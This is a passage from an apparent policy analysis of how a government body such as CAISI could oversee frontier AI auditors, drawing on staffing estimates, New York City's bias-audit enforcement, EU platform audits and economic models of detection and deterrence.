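CAISI's independence is also in doubt. In October the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, to report to the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report on the plan in The Information, in which a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics quoted in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could happen, but the influence would do little for an oversight body if auditors believed they could appeal a bad inspection to the White House.

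So far CAISI has had little influence on the largest decisions. Transformer reports that CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's Mythos model days before the government took the model offline, but that its results seem to have mattered little. No law requires developers or other federal agencies to act on its findings. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies hire their own evaluators. CAISI could check those evaluators, but nobody has yet given it that job.

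### The British comparison

The UK AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. The Associated Press puts the funding gap at about eightfold. The figures are consistent if Transformer counted CAISI's loan and the Associated Press did not, and both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. The UK government is also much smaller, and IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the British institute's share of public spending.

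The British institute's larger budget shows in its results. Transformer reports that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the institute and none found by CAISI. The institute has no direct regulatory powers, but it works with agencies that have authority, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister. Its record suggests that money and good connections can give a testing body influence without legal powers. But persuading a developer to fix a flaw is easier than disciplining an auditor, because the developer usually wants the flaw fixed too.

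### What larger budgets would pay for

Several proposals would enlarge CAISI, by very different amounts.

| Proposal | Money per year | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| House bill to establish CAISI in law | $20 million | Current work, somewhat expanded |
| IFP's "limited" version | $26 million | Basic evaluations and standards |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | Faster testing and more published reports |
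| IFP's "equipped" version | $84 million | All the tasks in the administration's AI Action Plan |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | $100 million | Testing, standards, and licensing and overseeing IVOs |
| Federation of American Scientists' "CAISI+" | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | 80–150 technical staff, a secure computing facility and emergency advice to the president |

The *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Great American AI Act from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office does not specify how much of the $100 million would go to overseeing IVOs and how much to CAISI's own testing. If Congress set one budget for both, a busy year of model releases could easily draw staff away from checking auditors, since few people outside CAISI would notice a missed inspection.

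The House bill's $20 million reflects the limit on what the committee could authorise more than an estimate of what CAISI needs. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, told Kratsios at a hearing in July that the right figure was probably closer to $100 million. He had offered an amendment for that amount and withdrawn it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need.

### Hiring from the industry it would oversee

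More money would help only if CAISI could find people to hire. Kratsios told the same hearing that experts in testing could easily earn more in the private sector. IFP assumed a salary of $195,200 in its estimates, near the top of the normal government pay scale, and thinks senior researchers would need more. The technical posts in NIST's request pay $143,913 or $169,279. The Great American AI Act would have let CAISI pay critical technical staff above the normal scale.

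Many people who know how to test frontier models learned at a developer. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, previously led alignment research on models at OpenAI. Burns came from Anthropic and lost the director's job partly for that reason. An oversight body that rejected everyone with this background would lose much of the available expertise. If it hired them freely, it would have to keep them off work involving their former employers, which is difficult with a small team and only six large developers.

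Overseeing auditors adds a second conflict of interest. The best person to inspect an audit firm has probably worked for one and may want to do so again. Kratsios wants experts to join the government for "tours of duty". This would keep their knowledge current, but most inspectors would expect to leave soon. An inspector with a year left might hesitate to fault a possible future employer. A temporary ban on joining inspected firms after leaving government would reduce this problem but make the government job less attractive.

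Companies are building the internal teams and hiring the outside auditors that the White House Accord calls for, which increases competition for people who could staff a future oversight body. Each new team also adds to the work that body would have.

Governments also differ in whether they can run tests themselves. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the roles of ten national institutes in three joint tests of AI models. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya's institute moved from labelling data to designing tasks, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running a model. They warn that taking part in an evaluation does not show that an institute could repeat it. An oversight body with excellent reviewers but no means of running models could not repeat an evaluation.

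### How many people would re-performance take?

As an illustration, suppose six developers each undergo two assessments a year, and re-performing one assessment takes 200 person-days, or five people working for eight weeks. Re-performing all twelve would take 2,400 person-days. A full-time employee works about 220 days a year, so the oversight body would need about 11 people, or about three if it re-performed only a quarter of the assessments.

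The 200-day figure is the least certain. As a rough comparison, the PCAOB has about 500 inspectors and reviews about 900 audits a year, which works out to about 120 working days per audit, although the inspectors have other duties and do not repeat the audits.

CAISI's expansion plan implies a much higher figure of more than 1,000 person-days per report, since its 34 new posts would add seven published reports a year by 2029. That overstates the time each report takes, because the new staff would also do research and unpublished testing. Even so, 200 days does not seem excessive for work that involves running a frontier model and understanding the results.

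The table shows how the answer changes, using IFP's $350,000 per employee.

| Assumptions | Person-days | Full-time staff | Staff cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 assessments, 200 days each | 2,400 | 11 | $3.8 million |
| Only a quarter re-performed | 600 | 3 | $1.0 million |
| All 12, at 50 days each | 600 | 3 | $1.0 million |
| All 12, at the PCAOB's 120 days | 1,440 | 7 | $2.3 million |
| All 12, at CAISI's implied 1,070 days | 12,840 | 58 | $20.4 million |
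| 12 developers instead of six, at 200 days | 4,800 | 22 | $7.6 million |
| Six developers, but staff spend half their time on other duties | 2,400 | 22 | $7.6 million |

The cost per employee matters less than the number of days. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, used $250,000 per NIST employee in *H.R. 9720* (2024). At that rate, the 11 people would cost $2.7 million instead of $3.8 million. Neither sum is large for a national government, but $3.8 million is a quarter of CAISI's 2026 budget.

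The estimate assumes that work arrives evenly through the year, but developers often release models close together. If four of the twelve assessments arrived in the same three months, re-performing them on time would take about 15 people. A team of 11 would have to finish late, skip an assessment or borrow staff.

It also treats experts as interchangeable. The Great American AI Act would have had IVOs assess risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, other weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. A specialist in one of these fields often cannot judge work in another. The oversight body would need eight specialists, two in each field so that they could check each other's judgment, even if it re-performed only three assessments a year. The three-person team in the table would have to rely on outside experts, some of whom would probably work for the auditors under review.

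This minimum is a greater burden where governments divide the work. Each EU member state must have at least one notifying authority, so many small authorities could each need experts to oversee a handful of certifiers. They could share staff or rely on national accreditation bodies, but an accreditor that normally assesses laboratories or lift inspectors would need to find AI experts too.

Equipment could cost more than staff. Some tests require the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* suggests that a fairly small cluster of 128 to 512 advanced chips might be enough, but that it would have to withstand attacks by foreign governments. Much of CAISI+'s set-up work would go into such a facility. Running tests on the developer's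 machines costs far less but leaves the oversight body dependent on the developer for access.

A body that only reads applications needs far fewer people than one that re-performs audits. If ten organisations applied for California's IVO designation and each application took 20 person-days to assess, one employee could assess them all in a year. Re-performing a single audit would take the same employee nearly as long. Illinois does not approve auditors, so it has no applications to assess.

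### When a small expert body is enough

A small body could plausibly manage. There are few frontier developers, so a dozen specialists could get to know each company's models and each auditor's habits, and they might find errors that a hundred generalists would miss. Transformer describes CAISI as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. The Federation of American Scientists wants to expand CAISI greatly, but credits it with consistently rigorous evaluations on its present budget.

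Re-performance should also take less work with practice. IFP expects most of CAISI's early technical work to go into building tests, many of which can run for years before they need major changes. An oversight body could reuse its own tests, or an auditor's if the auditor had to hand them over. If this cut the work per assessment from 200 days to 50, three people could in principle repeat all twelve.

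These savings have limits. IFP notes that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it failed because of a flawed question. They also have to try different tools and instructions to find out the most a model can do. AI tools could do much of the reading, but someone at the oversight body would still have to check that the tools had not missed what the auditor missed.

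A small body also needs strong powers, because it cannot make up for missing access with extra work. Three experts who could demand the model and the auditor's records, and publish what they found, would probably achieve more than thirty who had to ask permission. CAISI has to rely on voluntary agreements, and the administration can stop it from publishing. Raising its budget to $100 million would not change either constraint.

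Even with such powers, a small body would be vulnerable to staff departures. If one of three specialists left to work for a developer, the body would lose a third of its capacity and perhaps its only expert on biological weapons. Hiring a replacement at a government salary might take months, while assessments continued to arrive.

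## What happened where AI audits were already required?

The first compulsory audits in Illinois are more than a year away, but two older laws already require audits elsewhere. New York City has enforced a requirement for bias audits of hiring software since July 2023. The European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, including the algorithms that choose what users see. In both places, officials later rechecked some of what the first reviewers had passed and found faults.

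### Bias audits in New York City

The city's Local Law 144 covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that screens job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. For each sex, race and ethnicity, the auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people or gives them high scores, then divides it by the rate for the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75.

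American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination, but the law sets no pass mark. The city's guidance also doesn't require employers to act on a bad result, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. Employers must still post a summary of the audit on their websites and tell candidates about the tool, and the city can fine them up to $1,500 per violation per day.

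New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The definition includes no qualifications for auditors, and the city does not license them. The calculations are simple, but an auditor must choose the data and decide how to treat applicants who do not state their sex or race. Most published audits report impact ratios above 0.8, though some tools could fall below that level if the applicants with missing data fared badly.

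Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. An employer whose recruiters look at a score and then read the application might reasonably conclude that the tool is exempt, and does not have to publish that conclusion.

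This makes compliance difficult to measure from outside. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers during the law's first months of enforcement and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Fewer than 5% of the employers had therefore posted an audit. The other 373 may have used no such software, judged their software exempt or ignored the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. The figures are old, but an official searching employers' websites today would face the same problem.

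### What the state's auditors found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. To complain, applicants have to know that software rejected them, find the audit and recognise a fault in it. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which describes work with Cornell University and the research institute Data & Society, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits.

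The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results that December. Staff interviewed officials, read procedures and made test calls to 311, the city's general helpline. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer and did not record most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools.

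The department had received very few real complaints, and Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) notes that the department had not checked whether the helpline was passing them on. The low count was therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law. California's new register of AI auditors will similarly depend on complaints.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies with published bias audits, which it took from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results.

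The 17 are potential violations, and some companies may account for more than one, so the figures do not show what share of employers broke the law. The state's auditors may also have read the law more strictly than the city would. But even if half of their findings were mistaken, the department would have missed most of the real violations. The sample also left out companies that had published nothing, and the worst cases may well be among them.

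New York's reviewers could not blame missing evidence, as the inspector of Marlow's file could, because the state's auditors found much more in the same material. The department also had a formal enforcement workbook and an arrangement to get advice from the city's technology office, but it used neither when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

The department said in its defence that it had limited resources and that there was no evidence of widespread violations. The second argument is weak, because the department's methods were unlikely to produce such evidence. Timko and Schmidt, who work for a firm that sells bias audits, report that the department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to consult the technology office and to improve its reviews. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to look for violations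 without a complaint, or to investigate all of the 17 potential violations that the state had found, so it may never become clear how many of them were real.

The resource argument is harder to judge. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) puts the department's staff at 450, which would be very large for an overseer of AI audits, but most of them presumably work on its many other laws. The city plans to add 71 posts and has announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. If the department assigns some of them to bias audits, it could gain the technical skill it lacked. In the period the Comptroller examined, using the workbook would probably have helped more than hiring, and it would have cost very little.

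Bias audits are easy for an oversight body to check, because the reviewer needs no access to a dangerous model and the published result is a short table of ratios. An inspector of frontier AI evaluations would have far more to understand, so the New York figures cannot be used to estimate how many faults such an inspector would miss. A few dedicated specialists might do better than a consumer agency with many duties, even on harder material.

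### Audits of the largest online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, these companies must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audits cover how a platform moderates content, sells advertising, protects children, recommends posts or products, and assesses the risks it poses to society.

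The platform chooses its auditor. According to Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026), the auditor must have relevant expertise, must not have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, and cannot audit it for more than ten years in a row. The fee may not depend on the result. But the Act does not set up a body to license or inspect these auditors. The European Commission receives their reports and supervises the platforms, so it may discover a poor audit during an investigation, but it does not routinely repeat audits.

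Nineteen services published their first audits in late 2024. The accountancy firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out all but two. FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, a smaller specialist firm, audited Wikipedia. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* notes that many of the accountants already had business with the platforms.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts 16 of the 19 first overall opinions (84%) as negative. Deloitte found that Booking.com met only 33 of the 80 requirements that applied to it. These results are evidence that auditors do not always pass the companies that pay them.

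But many of the faults were ones an auditor can find in documents and records, such as incomplete transparency reports or late notices to users. The auditors were much more cautious about algorithms. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) found that EY, KPMG and Deloitte disclaimed any assurance about how the platforms' algorithms were designed, operated and monitored. An auditor can therefore report that a platform has met its duties on recommendations without vouching for the algorithms that make them.

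EY's contract with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also ruled out interpreting the law. Where the Act uses a vague word such as "timely", EY used Meta's definition, which was 72 hours for decisions on user complaints. The Act also requires platforms to offer recommendations that are not based on profiling. Campaign groups had objected that users had to keep reselecting Meta's setting for this. EY's report did not mention the problem.

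Frontier AI auditors in Illinois, who have no written standards to follow, could easily rely on a developer's definitions in the same way. The comparison is limited because the platform audits covered dozens of duties at once and did not test whether a model could help someone build a weapon. An auditor with one question and full access to a model might test it much more thoroughly.

### The same duties, different opinions

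*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how four of the first audit reports covered three duties that involve algorithms. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. The table summarises the checks the auditors described.

| Duty | EY on YouTube | EY on Facebook and Instagram | KPMG on TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users adjust their recommendations | Compared the recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Could not tell whether the settings had worked throughout the period |
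| Protect minors, including from advertising based on profiling | Claimed to have validated how YouTube identifies minors, but gave no method or accuracy figures | Accepted the age that users had stated | Gave no opinion on the general duty to protect minors, which the Commission was investigating |
| Do not target advertising with sensitive personal data | Checked that advertisers could choose only from permitted criteria | Noted that a contract made the "data controller" responsible for the data | Tested that the system blocked advertisements with banned keywords |

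Solarova and colleagues found that KPMG's audit of TikTok reached unfavourable conclusions where KPMG admitted the limits of its evidence, while YouTube received favourable conclusions on claims that the report did not support with figures. If this pattern is general, auditors have a reason to be vague. But four reports are too few to establish it, and TikTok was the only one of these platforms that KPMG audited, so the difference may have come from the platform rather than the auditor. Solarova and colleagues also had only the public versions of the reports. The confidential annexes may contain the missing figures, so an oversight body would need to read them before criticising anyone.

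The firms also disagreed about what to do when the Commission was already investigating a platform. EY gave no opinion on 14 of Facebook's obligations and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's, because the investigations might turn up contrary evidence. FTI audited X's risk assessments despite an open investigation and reported seeing no evidence that they were robust. Holznagel finds no basis in the Act for withholding an opinion because of an investigation, and argues that audits matter most where a regulator already suspects a breach.

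### When the Commission looked for itself

FTI was one of the auditors more willing to criticise their clients. But after reviewing X's internal processes, it concluded that X gave outside researchers the access to public data that the Act requires. Zornetta notes that this contradicted preliminary charges the Commission had already brought. The Commission later found that X had broken this duty.

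On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for obstructing researchers' access, keeping an inadequate public archive of advertisements, and misleading users with its paid blue checkmark. It was the first non-compliance decision under the Act, according to *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026). The Commission may have read the law differently from FTI, and it had other evidence and two years to investigate. But a researcher who trusted the audit would have expected access that X was obstructing.

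X's second audit appeared at about the same time as the fine. KPMG's analysis found no negative opinion on any individual obligation, although the auditor's overall opinion was negative because of the number of open Commission investigations. The Commission gave X 90 working days to correct the faults in data access and advertising, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, so it evidently thought X had not yet fixed them.

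In that second round, 19 of the 23 services with published reports received a negative overall opinion, but the share of negative opinions on individual obligations fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG, which audits some of these platforms, calls this a steady improvement. The platforms may well have improved, but more lenient auditing would also reduce the share of negative opinions. Only a second examination of the same evidence could distinguish between these explanations.

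Wikipedia's results show how unstable such figures can be. It met all 77 requirements that applied to it in the first round, but had the highest share of negative opinions of any service in the second. KPMG's counting method may explain part of the change. Wikipedia's second auditor gave one opinion for each article of the Act, and KPMG applied that opinion to every obligation in the article, so one fault could produce several negative results.

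The Commission has re-examined only a small part of this work. By January 2026 it had opened 15 investigations under the Act and concluded three. Two ended with binding commitments from the platform and one with the fine on X. By then, auditors had published 42 reports containing thousands of separate opinions, most of which nobody outside the audit firms had tested.

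## How much can a small oversight body detect and deter?

A small oversight body will not find many of the faults that auditors miss, but it may give auditors a reason to miss fewer. If it re-checks one audit in ten, it will miss nearly all of the auditors' mistakes. Re-checking at that rate may still be enough to deter careless auditing, depending on the penalty and on how many other auditors are careless at the same time.

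### Finding faults directly

Let m be the share of faults that auditors miss, s the share of audits that the oversight body re-checks, and d the chance that a re-check reveals a fault the auditor missed. The body catches a missed fault only if it re-checks that audit and spots the fault, so the chance of catching it is sd. If somebody fixes every fault the body spots, the share of faults that survive both checks is m(1 − sd).

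Suppose auditors miss 10% of 1,000 faults (m), or 100. The oversight body re-checks 10% of the audits (s), which contain ten of the missed faults, and spots 50% of those (d), or five. The other 95 remain, so re-checking reduces the share of faults that survive from 10% to 9.5%.

Doubling either s or d would bring it down to 9%, but to double s the body has to repeat twice as many audits, while to raise d it may only need better records. In the Marlow and Tern case, d was close to zero because Marlow had thrown away the model's answers, and no amount of re-checking would have recovered them. New York's consumer department had a similar problem with its bias audits. It reviewed all 32 companies in its sample and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations. If all 17 were real and the department's one was among them, its d was about 6%.

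Better auditors would help more than either change. Training that cut m from 10% to 9% would leave 8.55% of faults in place, with no change to the oversight body.

It is easy to overestimate d because it measures success only on faults that the auditor missed. An inspector who finds nine out of ten ordinary faults may do much worse on these, since the auditor has already caught the easy ones.

### The luck of a small sample

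The 9.5% is an average over many audits. Frontier AI has few, so luck matters a great deal. If auditors complete 40 audits in a year, four of them bad, and the body picks three at random, there is a 72% chance that it misses all four bad audits (36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38).

With ten re-checks, the chance of finding no bad audits falls to 30%, assuming the body recognises every bad audit it examines. If it recognises only half of them, the chance is 58%.

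| Audits re-checked out of 40 | Chance of finding none of the four bad ones | The same, if the body recognises only half of those it examines |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72% | 86% |
| 6 | 51% | 73% |
| 10 | 30% | 58% |
| 20 | 5% | 31% |
| 40 | 0% | 6% |

Ten full re-performances at 200 person-days each would occupy about nine people for a year. A body that size could do its work correctly, find nothing, and report in good faith that it had no concerns about the profession. That report would be weak evidence that the profession had no problems, and the legislature would probably not know how weak the evidence was.

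Choosing which audits to check by risk improves the odds of finding a bad one, if the body can tell which ones are risky. It should still choose some at random, because auditors will learn what attracts attention, and because honest mistakes like Marlow's can happen at firms with good records. If one auditor produced all four bad audits, finding one also gives the body a reason to check the other three.

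False alarms are a further problem. In a typical year the body re-checks one bad audit and nine sound ones. If it wrongly criticises 5% of the sound audits it examines, it can expect about 0.5 correct criticisms and 0.45 mistaken ones a year. Nearly half of its criticisms would be wrong, and auditors would have good reason to contest all of them.

### Deterrence

An auditor who cares only about money will cut corners when the gain, g, exceeds the expected loss, s × d × L, where L is the auditor's loss if the oversight body catches it.

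Suppose an auditor could save $100,000 by testing a model with its safeguards on instead of building the tools for a proper test. With s at 10% and d at 50%, its risk of detection is 5%, so cheating pays if detection would cost it less than $2 million in fines and lost clients. The expected loss is $50,000 if detection would cost $1 million, and $150,000 if it would cost $3 million.

Deterrence therefore has a threshold, while direct detection improves gradually. A body that re-checks 10% of audits catches the same few faults whether L is $1.9 million or $2.1 million, but in this example the larger sum changes how auditors behave. Suppose auditors miss 10% of all faults, 6% because they cut corners and 4% through honest error. A threat strong enough to stop all the corner-cutting would lower the share missed to 4%, and re-checks would lower it to 3.8%. The threat would prevent more than ten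 times as many misses as re-checks alone would catch.

A regulator that could set penalties as high as it liked could deter violations with only a tiny risk of detection, but the law limits penalties, as Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon (2020) point out in *Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity*. The US Constitution forbids excessive punishment, and the federal tax authority's penalty for negligently underreporting income is 20% of the unpaid tax. A firm also cannot lose more than it has. Faced with a larger fine, a specialist AI auditor with four employees and $300,000 in the bank might close, and its founders could open another firm the following month. Illinois does not require a licence, which would make this harder because the founders would have to persuade the oversight body to admit them again.

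Fear of punishment does less to prevent honest error. It might have led Marlow to double-check which version of the model it had, but Marlow's staff still would not have known how to run the test. The formula also depends on the risk that auditors believe they face, so experiments are needed to show whether real auditors respond to that risk.

### When there are more offenders than investigators

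So far the risk of detection has been treated as fixed, but a body with few investigators can pursue only a few cases, so each auditor's risk depends on how many others are cheating. Suppose the body can tell from complaints and quick file reviews who is cheating, but needs a full investigation to prove a case. If it can carry out R investigations a year and V auditors cheat, each cheater has an R/V chance of being punished, or is certain to be punished if V is no larger than R. Once V exceeds R × L/g, every cheater can expect to gain more than they lose.

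With two investigations a year and a penalty five times the gain, the expected loss equals the gain when there are ten offenders. A lone offender is certain to lose five times what it gained. Nine offenders each face a 22% risk of being penalized and an expected loss of 1.1 times the gain, so they would do better to stop. With 11 offenders, the risk falls to 18% and the expected loss to 0.9 times the gain, so others would do better to join them.

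In a market of 20 auditors, the same rules, penalties and staff can lead to two stable outcomes. If every firm is honest, none wants to be the only one cheating. If they all cheat, each has a 10% risk of being caught and an expected penalty of half what it gains by cheating, so none wants to be the only honest firm.

A temporary problem can therefore do lasting damage. If one of the two investigators leaves for a developer, the threshold drops from ten offenders to five. If six auditors are cheating at that moment, they will carry on and the others will join them. The body hires a replacement some months later, but by then there are 20 offenders, too many for two investigators to deter. It would need at least five investigations a year to make honesty the better choice again, but once the auditors had changed their behaviour, two would be enough.

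Economists have found this pattern in several settings. In Bond and Hagerty's *Preventing crime waves* (2009), it arises because an authority chooses its enforcement resources in advance and cannot easily add to them when offending rises. Nyborg and Telle's *The Role of Warnings in Regulation* (2003) shows that a regulator with a small budget can accidentally lose control if firms sometimes break rules by mistake. It also finds that warnings help prevent this, because the regulator does not have to prosecute firms that stop when warned.

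### Concentrating on a few

Kleiman and Kilmer argue in *The dynamics of deterrence* (2009) that a higher chance of punishment can reduce the amount of punishment an authority has to inflict, by moving people from frequent violations to few. In *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a post on the American law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Kleiman uses a two-person game to explain how an authority may be able to do this without hiring anyone.

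Al and Bob must each pay $10 to obey a rule or risk a $15 penalty for breaking it. Al chooses first, and the authority can punish only one of them. If both break the rule, each has a 50% chance of punishment and an expected cost of $7.50, which is less than $10. Al can work out that Bob will follow his example, so both break the rule and one pays the penalty.

Now the authority announces that if both offend, it will punish Al. Al is then sure to be penalized $15 if he offends, so he obeys. That leaves Bob as the only possible offender, so he obeys too, and the authority punishes nobody. In theory this works for a list of any length, so our 20 auditors would all behave if the oversight body published the order in which it would investigate offenders, even if it could investigate only one.

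The scheme's weakness is that the threat to auditors further down the list depends on those above them complying. Chassang and colleagues study what happens when some people cannot comply, however strong the threat. Suppose there are 100 auditors, the body can investigate ten a year, and a fifth of the auditors lack the skill to meet the standard. About ten of the first 50 on the list will fail, and investigating them uses up the year's capacity, so the other 50 have nothing to fear. For the threat to reach everyone, the body must be able to investigate a larger share of auditors than will fail regardless. That could be hard in a young field such as AI auditing, where many firms are still learning the work. Helping and training the weakest firms, or refusing to admit them, would free investigators for the dishonest ones.

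When Chassang and colleagues tried the scheme with volunteers in a laboratory, enforcement in a known order worked better than random enforcement, but not as well as the theory predicts. Players under the random rule also did not always settle into the bad outcome. Telling players their current place in the queue, given what others had done, helped more than telling them how many had complied overall.

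Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang (2024), in *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, tested the idea in a field trial in Jesús María, a district of Lima. They randomly divided 13,432 people who were late with their property taxes into two groups. The city's main constraint was that it could seize money from bank accounts only about 400 times a month. In one group, it followed its usual practice of sending legal notices to most people and later seizing money from some who had not paid. In the other, it gave the 400 highest-ranked people a deadline of about six weeks, and as they paid, it moved others up to take their place.

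Over five months the city collected 9.2% more from the second group, or 7.5% more after correcting for a few large payments. It seized money almost equally often in both groups (533 and 531 times). Concentrating enforcement made people in the lowest group, who learned of their debt but had no date for its enforcement, slightly less likely to pay. An ordinary legal notice worked about as well as a place in the top group, even though the city enforced such notices weakly. This suggests that people were not calculating their risk as carefully as Al and Bob.

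A late taxpayer is also much easier to identify than a careless auditor. The city knew who had paid, but an oversight body has to investigate the auditor at the top of its list to learn whether it has done anything wrong. If the body recognises only half of the bad audits it examines, a careless auditor in that position faces a 50% risk of punishment instead of a certain one. To deter it, the penalty would have to be at least twice what it gains from a bad audit, so a penalty of five times the gain would still work.

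Lemos and Stein (2010) propose targeting the worst violators instead of publishing a list. Nobody wants to stand out, so the worst improve, which exposes the next worst. Lemos and Stein call this a "cascaded retreat". An oversight body could target the auditors with the worst audit files, though auditors might then compete to have the tidiest file rather than to run the best test.

Overload may not be the main danger at the frontier. With two investigations a year and a penalty five times the gain, eight auditors could all cheat and each would still face an expected penalty of 1.25 times the gain. With fewer than ten auditors, the expected penalty exceeds the gain even if all of them cheat. California's register will cover audits of many ordinary business systems and could easily list more than ten auditors.

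### Two checks with the same blind spot

Two checks that each miss 10% of faults would together miss only 1% if their mistakes were independent, but they rarely are. Suppose half of the auditor's misses come from a weakness that the inspector shares, so the inspector misses all of those too, and the inspector finds 90% of the rest. Then 5.5% of faults survive, more than five times as many as if the mistakes were independent.

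AI auditors and their overseers could share weaknesses if, for example, they learned to test models at the same developer, or use the same public question set and scoring software. If both use the same AI model to read thousands of answers, they will tend to overlook the same ones. The most serious problem may be relying on the auditor's file. An inspector who works only from the file sees only the evidence the auditor chose to keep, and inherits any mistakes the auditor made in collecting it. A less skilled inspector with direct access to the model could be more useful than an expert who has only the file.

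People also behave differently when they know that someone else is checking. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at nuclear plants, as many experts urged after the attacks of 11 September 2001, can reduce security in three ways. A single failure can defeat several guards at once, as when one of them is working for the attackers. Each guard may relax because others are on duty, which Sagan calls social shirking. Managers who feel safer may take greater risks. Similarly, an auditor might skip a tedious test because an inspector could catch any mistake, while the inspector assumes the auditor ran it. The developer, with two sets of approvals, might release a model it would otherwise have held back.

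If auditors relax even slightly, they can cancel the direct benefit of a small oversight body. If auditors who miss 10% of faults without oversight become less careful under it and miss 11%, re-checks at the earlier rates leave 10.45% of faults in place, which is worse for the public than having no oversight body. The break-even point is a miss rate of about 10.5%.

This does not mean that oversight usually backfires. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with increasing numbers of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including failures with a common cause. Bunn replies in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that Sagan's arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and that more guards could still bring a large benefit. An oversight body can also punish the auditors it checks,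 which a second guard cannot do to the first. A credible threat of punishment should make auditors more careful, but a visit that everybody knows is a formality may well make them less careful.

### Must every checker have a checker?

If auditors need an oversight body because they might be careless or dishonest, the oversight body seems to need one too. The sociologist Susan Shapiro described this problem in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (1987). People rely on strangers whose work they cannot judge, such as surgeons, fund managers and accountants. To feel safer, they turn to a second group of strangers who license, inspect or insure the first. But these guardians also know more than the people they protect, work out of their sight, and can lie, take bribes or ignore what they find. When a guardian fails, people usually respond by appointing another, whom they must also trust.

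Shapiro observes that guardians who cannot judge results rely on procedure. An accountant who follows the basic steps has met the professional norm even if the audit misses a fraud. Similarly, an oversight body that could not re-run a model could confirm that Marlow had followed its written method even if Marlow's report was wrong. Shapiro adds that overlapping guardians sometimes make up for one another's failures, but they can also fail in a chain when each has relied on the one before.

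Power's *The Audit Society* describes how auditing in Britain and North America began spreading in the early 1980s from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental policy, largely because politicians wanted accountability. Its subtitle, *Rituals of Verification*, reflects the worry that an audit can reassure people without telling them much. Power (2019) softened this view in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, which holds that auditing does not inherently undermine the value of the work it examines and may add to it.

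A third layer of checking would catch very few additional faults. If a new body re-examines a tenth of the oversight body's re-checks and finds half of the faults the oversight body missed in them, the share of surviving faults falls only from 9.5% to 9.475%. A third layer therefore needs a different justification, such as keeping the oversight body honest.

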